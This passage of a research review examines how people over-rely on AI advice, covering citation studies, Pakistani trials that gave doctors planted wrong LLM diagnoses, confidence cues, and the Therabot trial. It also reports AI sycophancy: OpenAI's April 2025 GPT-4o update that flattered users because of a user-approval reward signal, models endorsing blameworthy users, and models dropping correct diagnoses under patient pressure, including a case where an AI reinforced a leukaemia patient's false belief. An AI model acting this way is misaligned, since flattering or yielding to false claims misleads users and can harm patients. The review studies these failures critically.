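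People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations increased trust more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and checking only meant holding the mouse over a number to see the web address. This fits the idea that citations reassure people who don't read them. But the experiment measured trust rather than acceptance, since participants never had to decide whether an answer was right.

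Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did measure acceptance, and their result points in the opposite direction. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional assistant. The researchers varied whether each answer was correct and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. The table shows how often participants submitted the assistant's answer.

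| | No sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right answer, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answer, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong answer, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, while explanations raised acceptance of both. People still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so opening a source may not have caused the difference.

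*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern for chatbots that analyse data. The chatbot's citations open a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. In crowdsourced experiments, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had no explanation.

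The difference probably lies in what the sources contained. Kim and colleagues got their wrong answers by asking a model to argue for the incorrect option, but the pages attached to those answers were real and mostly accurate. Participants who opened one had a fair chance of finding the answer contradicted, and 45 wrote that they had gone against the assistant for that reason. CORA's model wrote its answers from the passages it cited, so those passages were less likely to plainly contradict its mistakes. If so, citations protect users from answers that contradict their sources, but much less from answers that misread them. No experiment has yet tested both kinds of error on the same people.

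Medical training may make people less likely to accept a well-presented error. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations were much less persuasive to people with clinical training, though they still had some effect, which is a reason not to apply the lay results directly to doctors. Chanda and colleagues found that accuracy improved at every level of experience, but this doesn't show that senior physicians were better at resisting wrong advice, and with 48 cases in all, the study was too small to compare experience levels.

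Two other studies asked clinicians about trust. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a retrieval chatbot that shows the source text beside each answer. They preferred UroBot for accuracy, verifiability and trust. UroBot also gave more correct recommendations, 73% against 50%, so much of that preference may have been justified. In a randomised trial with 356 clinicians, Adams, Marx and colleagues found that linking each claim in a treatment recommendation to a guideline raised trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Higher trust is good if the recommendations are right, but neither study shows what the clinicians would have done with a wrong recommendation whose citations looked just as good.

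### Automation bias or misplaced trust in a source?

Earlier experiments on doctors, including the Lahore trials with planted errors, presented a language model's advice without evidence, so they couldn't show whether doctors defer to automated advice in general or respond to what accompanies it. Chanda and colleagues argue for the second view. A physician with a blanket automation bias would have accepted CORA's answers however the citations looked. When these physicians saw no support for an answer, they rejected 23 of 25 wrong answers and 33 of 50 right ones. The researchers call the problem *grounding miscalibration*, meaning that an answer's apparent support doesn't reliably indicate whether it is correct.

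The counts rule out blanket acceptance in this experiment. They are less informative about ordinary practice, because the procedure made physicians read and rate every source before giving a final answer. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues skipped that check when they could. A physician between appointments may do the same, and then the mere presence of a reference could matter more than its content.

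Chanda and colleagues also attribute the failure to the display, which made wrong answers look well founded, rather than to the physicians' judgment of the citations. The two are hard to separate. The physicians could read the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and still saw support for nearly half of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct ones. The researchers themselves say that physicians didn't reliably distinguish a source on the topic from one that established the answer.

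They suggest that such assistants warn users when a search finds little, indicate whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and require an explicit check before users revise an answer. The experiment already included such a check, because physicians had to rate every source before they could change anything. Even so, 15 times they rated the sources as supportive and then abandoned a correct answer.

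## The Lahore trials: doctors given deliberately wrong advice

The dermatology experiment relied on the assistant's own mistakes, so it had few cases of wrong advice to study. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan avoided this shortage by planting errors in two randomised trials. The first measured how far the errors lowered doctors' diagnostic scores. The second tested whether a warning light beside each answer would help.

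### Six cases, three planted errors

The preprint of the first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians who worked through six written cases between June and August 2025. *NEJM AI* published the trial in 2026. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which taught them to evaluate a model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes for the six cases, and for each one they could open a recommendation from GPT-4o and use ordinary reference works. The recommendations contained no errors for 22 of the physicians, but the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six available to the other 22.

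The physician Azra Bihorac (2026) recounts one of the cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness. The recommended diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, and the recommendation cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case. A doctor could have caught this error by rereading the case.

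Three physicians scored the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses, their evidence for and against each, and their proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The researchers scored the top diagnosis separately. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
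|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group averaged about 62% on the flawed cases, for both reasoning and top diagnosis. That is a fall of 23 to 29 points, but the doctors still often reached a good answer despite the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Some doctors therefore never saw the wrong advice, and its effect on those who did was presumably larger than the averages suggest.

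### What the 14-point gap measures

The comparison group had error-free advice, so the gap includes the benefit of good advice as well as any harm from being misled. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of giving doctors an assistant. Suppose a doctor would score 75% alone and 85% with good advice. If she recognises a wrong diagnosis and ignores it, she still scores 75%, ten points below a colleague who got good advice, although she has shown no automation bias.

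A little algebra separates the two effects. Let $b$ be the points that right advice adds to a doctor's unaided score, $h$ the points that wrong advice takes away, and $e$ the share of advice that is wrong. The net effect of having the assistant is

$$(1-e)\,b - e\,h$$

In the error-free group $e$ was 0, so the net effect was $b$. In the other group $e$ was one half, so it was $(b-h)/2$. The difference between the groups is therefore

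$$b - \frac{b-h}{2} = \frac{b+h}{2}$$

If this is 14 points, $b$ and $h$ add up to 28, but we can't tell from the trial how the 28 points divide between them. The division matters because an assistant helps on balance only while $e$ is below $b/(b+h)$. The assistant can be wrong up to half the time if right advice adds 14 points, but only about 11% of the time if it adds 3. The calculation assumes that a bad recommendation doesn't change how doctors treat the good ones. It might, since a doctor who notices one invented test may distrust all the advice that follows.

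Qazi and colleagues attribute the whole drop to automation bias, but they would have needed a third group without ChatGPT to establish that. A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour included an unaided baseline. As Bihorac describes it, 457 US clinicians judged cases of acute respiratory failure, and their accuracy fell 11.3 points below that baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. Because the clinicians had no help at baseline, a lack of good advice can't explain the fall. The result is good evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, although the model interpreted chest X-rays and did not write fluent text.

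The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. One possible reason the effect was smaller in Lahore is that the doctors there had to choose to open the suggestions, while the radiologists saw one every time.

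### Access compared with no access

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, measured the net effect of access to a language model, without planting any errors. They gave some physicians a model in addition to the usual references and others only the references. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians who took part, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

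So these physicians had access to a source that outperformed them and gained almost nothing from it, which is closer to under-reliance than over-reliance. Some of them may simply have asked it poor questions. The results are also old, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites more recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are first trained in AI. The Lahore doctors had that training, so they may have gained more from good advice than Goh's physicians did. If so, more of the 14-point gap would come from losing that help and less from being harmed by the wrong advice.

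The two trials' findings are compatible. Doctors can underuse a good assistant on average and still make some mistakes by following its advice, as the physicians in the dermatology experiment did.

### A traffic light for each answer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice given to both groups contained errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

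According to the registered plan, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces, the light's colour depends on the average of three ratings of confidence in the recommendation, one each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. If the test accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 40% would average 70% and produce a red light, while three ratings of 96% would produce an orange one. Only two of the raters are independent of the advice, because GPT-5.1 is also the model being rated.

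Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The second trial had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much wrong advice lowered scores or what share of that drop the ratings reversed. The 14-point drop in the first trial can't be used as the baseline, because the second trial used a newer model.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average across cases with sound and flawed advice. If the doctors did no better on the three sound cases, they gained about 15 points on the flawed ones. They may instead have improved on both, because the ratings also gave them a reason to accept good advice. Or they may have become warier of all advice, gaining more than 15 points on the flawed cases and losing some on the sound ones.

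Making doctors wary of all advice would be a poor remedy in practice. A doctor who ignores all advice avoids the harm, $eh$, but gives up the benefit, $(1-e)b$. When half the advice is wrong, she is better off ignoring it if wrong advice does more harm than right advice does good. When one recommendation in eight is wrong, as in the dermatology experiment, she is better off only if wrong advice does more than seven times as much harm as right advice does good. A cue that only made doctors suspicious could therefore succeed in Lahore and fail in a hospital. The case-by-case light should do better, but the doctors saw it together with the general accuracy figure, so the trial can't separate their effects.

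More seriously, the light is probably least reliable on the errors that hospitals most need it to catch, which are those a model makes on its own. A person chose the planted errors, often in cases that a good model would get right, so the three raters have a fair chance of spotting them. When a model errs on its own, the case may be misleading or the medical literature thin, and other models may well make the same mistake. GPT-5.1 would also be rating its own reasoning.

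Doctors might then trust the light instead of the advice. Green appears only when three models agree completely, so it is rare and likely to be persuasive, even though the plan keeps a standard safety warning on the screen. Orange covers everything from just above average to almost certain, and a doctor who sees it on most cases may stop noticing it. Researchers could test for misplaced trust by showing a green light beside some wrong answers and a red one beside some right ones, then comparing the doctors' decisions with those of colleagues who saw no light.

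### Deciding first, and explanations

An older remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this along with other ways of interrupting quick acceptance, such as making people wait for the advice. Participants who used these designs relied less on wrong suggestions than those who only got explanations, but they rated the most protective designs lowest. Hospitals that choose software partly on user satisfaction may therefore be reluctant to adopt them.

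Evidence from doctors is less encouraging. Every physician in the dermatology experiment decided first, but they still gave up right answers after wrong advice. Bihorac describes two further trials from 2026. In one, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds with an AI system that became steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgment first didn't improve their overall accuracy. In the other, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft gave 70 US physicians written cases. Reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

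The Stanford and Microsoft trial also showed that deciding first can backfire if the doctor shares her decision with the AI. In 58 exchanges the researchers examined, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, but only 3% when it answered first. A doctor who types in her own list and gets it back may mistake it for an independent second opinion. It would be safer for her to write her list down without giving it to the model.

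Explanations are the other established remedy, and they help mainly when they make an answer easier to check. For example, highlighting a step in a calculation lets the reader redo that step. In Jabbour's study, the software showed clinicians which areas of the X-ray the model had used, but this recovered little of the lost accuracy. Clinicians can't tell from the highlighted areas whether the model interpreted them correctly, so they still have to read the X-ray themselves.

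A written explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing to some readers. Columbia DBMI describes a dermatology experiment in which explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. They seem to have resisted bad advice better than the Lahore doctors did, perhaps because a physician can check an explanation more easily against a visible skin condition than against a complicated written history.

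### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

Neither Lahore trial tested whether the doctors would have followed the same mistakes from a colleague as readily as from ChatGPT.

In October 2026, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* reported a randomised study of internal medicine faculty. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. This counts against the idea that doctors have a special trust in machines. It doesn't show that they relied on the advice appropriately, because following a good recommendation is right whoever wrote it, and equal rates of adoption could include equal rates of accepting errors.

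In an earlier experiment, reported in 2021, Gaube, Suresh, Raue and their colleagues varied both the accuracy of the advice and its label. According to their own account, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, they showed chest X-rays to radiologists and to internal and emergency physicians, along with advice that was either right or wrong. The advice was labelled as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist, though human experts had written all of it. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses significantly less accurate whichever label it carried.

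That result also complicates research on *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies find this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. Doctors may well say they distrust a machine more than a colleague, yet act on its advice much as they would on the colleague's.

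If so, a notice that an answer came from AI will do little to prevent over-reliance. The Lahore doctors knew that their advice came from ChatGPT and had spent 20 hours learning about its weaknesses. A habit of checking advice from any source would also help with errors passed on by a colleague, as in *Lacey v. State Farm*. Doctors can question a colleague, though, as Bihorac illustrates from her own ward rounds. If a resident proposes ALS, she can ask which finding suggested it and what the resident makes of the drooping eyelids. In the second Lahore trial, doctors couldn't question ChatGPT because the researchers had prepared its text in advance to give everyone the same advice.

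### How far the results apply to a clinic

Both trials were small and took place in Pakistan. The number of cases limits the findings more than the number of doctors does, because each result depends on just three flawed recommendations. If those three errors had been subtler, the first trial might have found a much larger gap, and the light might have failed.

The high error rate exaggerates the total harm, since an assistant that is wrong half the time will mislead people more often than one that is wrong occasionally. But it may understate the harm from each error, because a doctor who has already noticed two mistakes in an hour is on her guard, and after months of good answers she may have stopped checking. In the mammogram experiment, the radiologists saw only ten good suggestions before the first bad one, yet when a suggestion was wrong, most of the less experienced radiologists' ratings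 were wrong too.

The Lahore trials also used a general chatbot. A clinical product with a library of guidelines may make fewer errors than ChatGPT, but its references may make the remaining errors more persuasive. A trial that planted errors in such a product's answers, with genuine references attached, would show which effect is larger.

Trials with real patients have to look for over-reliance indirectly, because researchers can't ethically plant errors in someone's care. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained software to tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. They take this as compelling evidence that the physicians hadn't simply adopted the model's text. Wholesale copying does seem unlikely, but a physician who accepted one wrong diagnosis in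 fifty would barely affect this comparison. To find such cases, a hospital would have to identify the chatbot's errors and check what each physician did next.

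## Agreeable and engaging assistants: do users trust them more?

The doctors in the Lahore trials read advice that researchers had prepared, so nothing they typed could change it. A live chatbot's answers depend partly on what the user says, and training can push those answers towards what the user wants to hear. In most experiments, people like and trust an agreeable assistant more. Far fewer studies have tested whether they also accept more wrong answers from it.

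### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

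OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later one explains that OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also reward answers that please them, and they can't mark down errors they haven't noticed.

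An invented example shows how the weighting matters. A user asks whether to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and quality has the rest, the total rewards are

$$\text{candid: } 0.9(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.9 - 0.4w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

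The candid reply gets a higher reward when $w$ is below about 0.43. Above that, training makes flattery more likely, even though nobody intended to reward it.

OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights it gave its reward signals. It thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It hasn't reported an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

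OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good before release, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. That trial used measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it probably had the same bias as the training signal. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision. The company now says it will block a release over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

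### Sycophantic advice about quarrels

OpenAI's accounts describe the model's behavior but not its effect on users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and report that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher, and the labels on the paper's chart suggest that this means percentage points, for a rate of about 87%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had blamed, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models endorsed 47% of a set of statements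 about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

These percentages cover only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which a typical model gave to 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that under other ways of counting, the models still endorsed users far more than people did.

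The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had blamed in a quarrel, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after the approving replies.

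| Outcome | Read a reply (804 people) | Read a reply labelled human or AI (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
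| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. In the live chat, people who had talked to the approving model were about 10% less willing to repair the conflict and 13% more willing to use the model again. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received the critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

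The main weakness is the lack of a neutral adviser. Every comparison is between people who received replies defending them and people who received replies criticising them, so some of the gap in willingness to apologise may come from criticism making people feel guiltier. The ratings have the same problem, since users may have disliked the criticism more than they enjoyed the praise. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

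Accepting the approving reply was not always a mistake, either. In the imagined quarrels, most people would say that the participant was at fault, so anyone who believed the reply was accepting bad advice. In the live chat, nobody established who was right, and a participant who had done nothing wrong had no reason to apologise. The evidence for the "dependence" in the title is weaker still, because it comes from what people said they would do after a single encounter with the adviser.

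In the experiment with labels, participants trusted the AI less but were still swayed by it. They rated a reply's quality 0.64 points higher and the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher when the researchers attributed the reply to a person than when they attributed the same reply to an AI. Yet the approving replies shifted participants' view of the quarrel by about as much under either label. Similarly, the radiologists who gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI were still misled by it.

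Approval had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. People often described the sycophantic model as "fair" or "honest", and in the preprint's analysis they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who had talked to the critical model. Warnings that depend on users recognising flattery may therefore not work well.

### Praise and agreement varied separately

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested the effects of praise and agreement separately by having 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Two versions adopted the participant's view, and two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one was complimentary and the other neutral. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

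| | Adopted the user's view | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the complimentary chatbot seem less sincere and the neutral one seem more sincere. Trust followed the same pattern in Sun and Wang's analysis. Professional assistants mostly write in a neutral style. If the result holds for them, a lawyer may mistake an assistant's agreement for independent judgment, though she might have been suspicious if the same agreement had come with compliments.

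The effect was small, however, and participants barely noticed the difference in style. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and praise, and the neutral ones 4.81. Participants' attitudes to self-driving cars didn't change significantly on average, but this is weak evidence about persuasion, because a chatbot that agrees with everyone would push supporters and sceptics in opposite directions and the shifts would cancel out. The topic was also a matter of opinion, so the experiment couldn't test whether participants would accept wrong answers.

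### When a patient insists on the wrong diagnosis

Medical questions usually have a right answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 an AI reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after two doctors who had written a study the AI cited told his son the AI was wrong. By the time he agreed to be treated, it was too late to save him.

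Manoranjan and colleagues tested how easily such a belief changes a model's diagnosis. They gave nine models 1,391 written cases, and each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. A second model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on one wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. The patient's belief became the model's leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the belief was a plausible alternative, the rate was 32.1%, and the best two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted it 10.7% and 15.7% of the time.

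Some patients claimed to have a disease that the researchers had made up, such as "Vorliera syndrome". Google's Gemma-3-27B adopted the invented diagnosis half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never. Success also depended on how the patients argued. Those who said their case was rare and that doctors had always dismissed them succeeded in 43.0% of conversations.

Models also often dropped their leading diagnosis for a third one that the patient hadn't mentioned. A patient who expressed mild doubt without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for one. Asking "are you sure?" is therefore a poor way to check an assistant, since a changed answer may only reflect the question. Some of the changes may have been improvements, though, because many of the cases were hard enough that a good model would often be wrong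 at first.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, counted only failures that began with a right answer when they tested challenges. They put 500 medical questions to five open models. After a correct reply, the simulated user contradicted it once with a false claim that a physician had checked. Across 1.2 million trials, including a version in which the false claim came with the original question, they found:

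| User's false claim | Model sided with it |
|---|---|
| In the original question | 2.53% |
| After the model had answered correctly | 6.99% |
| After a correct answer, from a self-described layperson | 5.05% |
| After a correct answer, from a self-described physician | 9.01% |

The difference between laypeople and physicians matters for professional assistants because their users are the most likely to be presented to the model as experts. If a doctor misremembers a fact and challenges a correct answer, the assistant may repeat her mistake. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.41% to 14.12%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest rate and also graded all the trials, but its grades agreed closely with human raters' on a sample of 480.

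*Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, which found much higher rates. Four small models that can read medical images answered yes-or-no questions about scans, and a simulated user then disputed each correct answer up to ten times. The models abandoned 80.1% of these answers, most of them at the first challenge. The models had at most 8 billion weights and were instructed not to refuse. Because there were only two possible answers, changing an answer also meant adopting the user's claim. The 80.1% is therefore a poor guide to how larger models answer open questions, for which the other two tests are more relevant.

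### What made the models hold firm

Medical training helped in the only comparison that isolates its effect. MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B share a base model, and under pressure to accept a plausible wrong diagnosis, the medical version changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations, compared with 79.2% for the general one. MedGemma-27B still adopted an invented disease about a quarter of the time. The smaller MedGemma-4B did worst in the test with scans, where it abandoned 99.6% of its correct answers, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't test the general model it came from, so it is unclear whether medical training made it better or worse.

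Manoranjan and colleagues also found that larger models changed their diagnoses less often. Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the system prompt to imitate retrieval. This reduced sycophancy from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim came with the question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the claim came as a later challenge. Real retrieval would probably help less because it doesn't always find the right passage.

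Fake evidence had less predictable effects. When a user cited invented guidelines in the original question, Ping and colleagues' models sided with the false claim more often. When the user cited them after the model had answered, the models sided with the claim less often and examined the evidence more closely in their written reasoning. In the scan test, a forged prescription raised one model's rate of abandoning correct answers from 45.9% to 89.6% and lowered another's from 77.7% to 50.9%. Models sometimes stated that the prescription didn't change what the scan showed, then adopted its answer anyway. Such a reply could easily reassure a doctor who reads it for signs of careful reasoning.

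Sycophancy also varied more between questions than between models in Ping and colleagues' data. A developer who tests an assistant on a few questions could therefore get a misleadingly good result just because of which questions they chose.

None of these three tests included a human user, so their percentages measure only how often a model repeats back a false belief. They don't measure how many patients would have changed their minds if the model had disagreed with them.

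### Therabot: an engaging assistant that seems to help

Therapy depends on people coming back, so it helps if a therapist is easy to talk to. Researchers at Dartmouth College had this in mind when they built Therabot, a chatbot for people with depression, anxiety or eating problems. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes their complaint that companion chatbots can be highly engaging but aren't trained to handle clinical symptoms. They fine-tuned Therabot on therapist-patient dialogues that experts wrote for it, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a standard treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour.

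In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues tested the chatbot on 210 adults, giving 106 the app and putting the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of eating disorders. All three groups improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list.

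Those percentages are changes among Therabot users alone. People on a waiting list often improve somewhat too, so the app's effect is smaller than 51%. The trial also doesn't show whether the therapy helped or whether any friendly, attentive program would have done as well. Heinz and colleagues say future trials should compare Therabot with another active treatment.

Users sent 260 messages on average and spent 6.18 hours with the app, which the team equates to about eight therapy sessions. Their bond with the program averaged 3.59 on a questionnaire about trust and collaboration in therapy, similar to scores for human outpatient therapists. Use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. The senior author, Nicholas Jacobson, said the team hadn't expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend".

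The published outcomes cover symptoms, users' bond with Therabot, use and satisfaction, but not whether users accepted bad advice uncritically. Staff had to correct inappropriate replies 13 times, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. That is about one correction for every 2,000 messages users sent, although staff may have missed some errors. They also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. The trial didn't test how Therabot would perform in a clinic without this supervision.

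The trial is still a good reason not to treat engagement itself as harm. A patient who opens the app at 3 a.m. and works through an exercise is using it as intended. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, Therabot was in beta testing, several more trials were under way or planned, and Jacobson and Heinz had founded a company to release it. They now have a financial as well as a clinical interest in engagement.

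### Liking an assistant and believing its mistakes

Users can like an assistant, trust it, return to it or accept its false advice, and each can happen without the others. Only accepting false advice is over-reliance. A patient may enjoy talking to a chatbot but ignore what it recommends. A nurse may distrust a dosing assistant, use it every shift because the hospital requires it, and still copy down a wrong dose when she is tired.

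OpenAI's user trial measured approval and use. Sun and Wang measured trust and people's intention to keep using the chatbot, while the Therabot trial measured satisfaction, actual use and users' bond with the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues went further by recording how advice changed people's judgments, but only the imagined quarrels in their research had anything close to a wrong answer.

*The Decision to Verify* measured whether people accepted a chatbot's answers, and found that they agreed with a wrong chatbot more often when it was warm. Warmth didn't affect how much they checked, and it didn't significantly affect their overall accuracy. Only seven participants mentioned warmth in their comments, and they disagreed about whether it made the chatbot more credible. The paper suggests that warmth makes people more likely to side with the chatbot when sources conflict, without their noticing.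 That is plausible, but the effect on wrong answers is probably modest, since it doesn't show up in overall accuracy.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with chatbots that differed in sycophancy. Most couldn't tell the difference, and they didn't notice when sycophancy had led them to over-rely on an answer. Unlike the people discussing their quarrels, they found the less sycophantic chatbot more engaging and felt they improved more with it. People with a problem to solve may value being challenged more than people who want support do. But one participant rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted their mistaken theory.

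*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closest to testing personalisation. Participants decide whether to accept a budget that experts recommend for a fictional project, talk to an assistant that argues against the experts, and then decide again. The counterarguments are the same for everyone, but the researchers vary whether the assistant personalises its replies and whether it adds praise and emojis. This can separate the effect of an argument from the effect of how it is presented. However, the study covers only one conversation about a fictional project and uses the experts' opinion as a proxy for the right answer.

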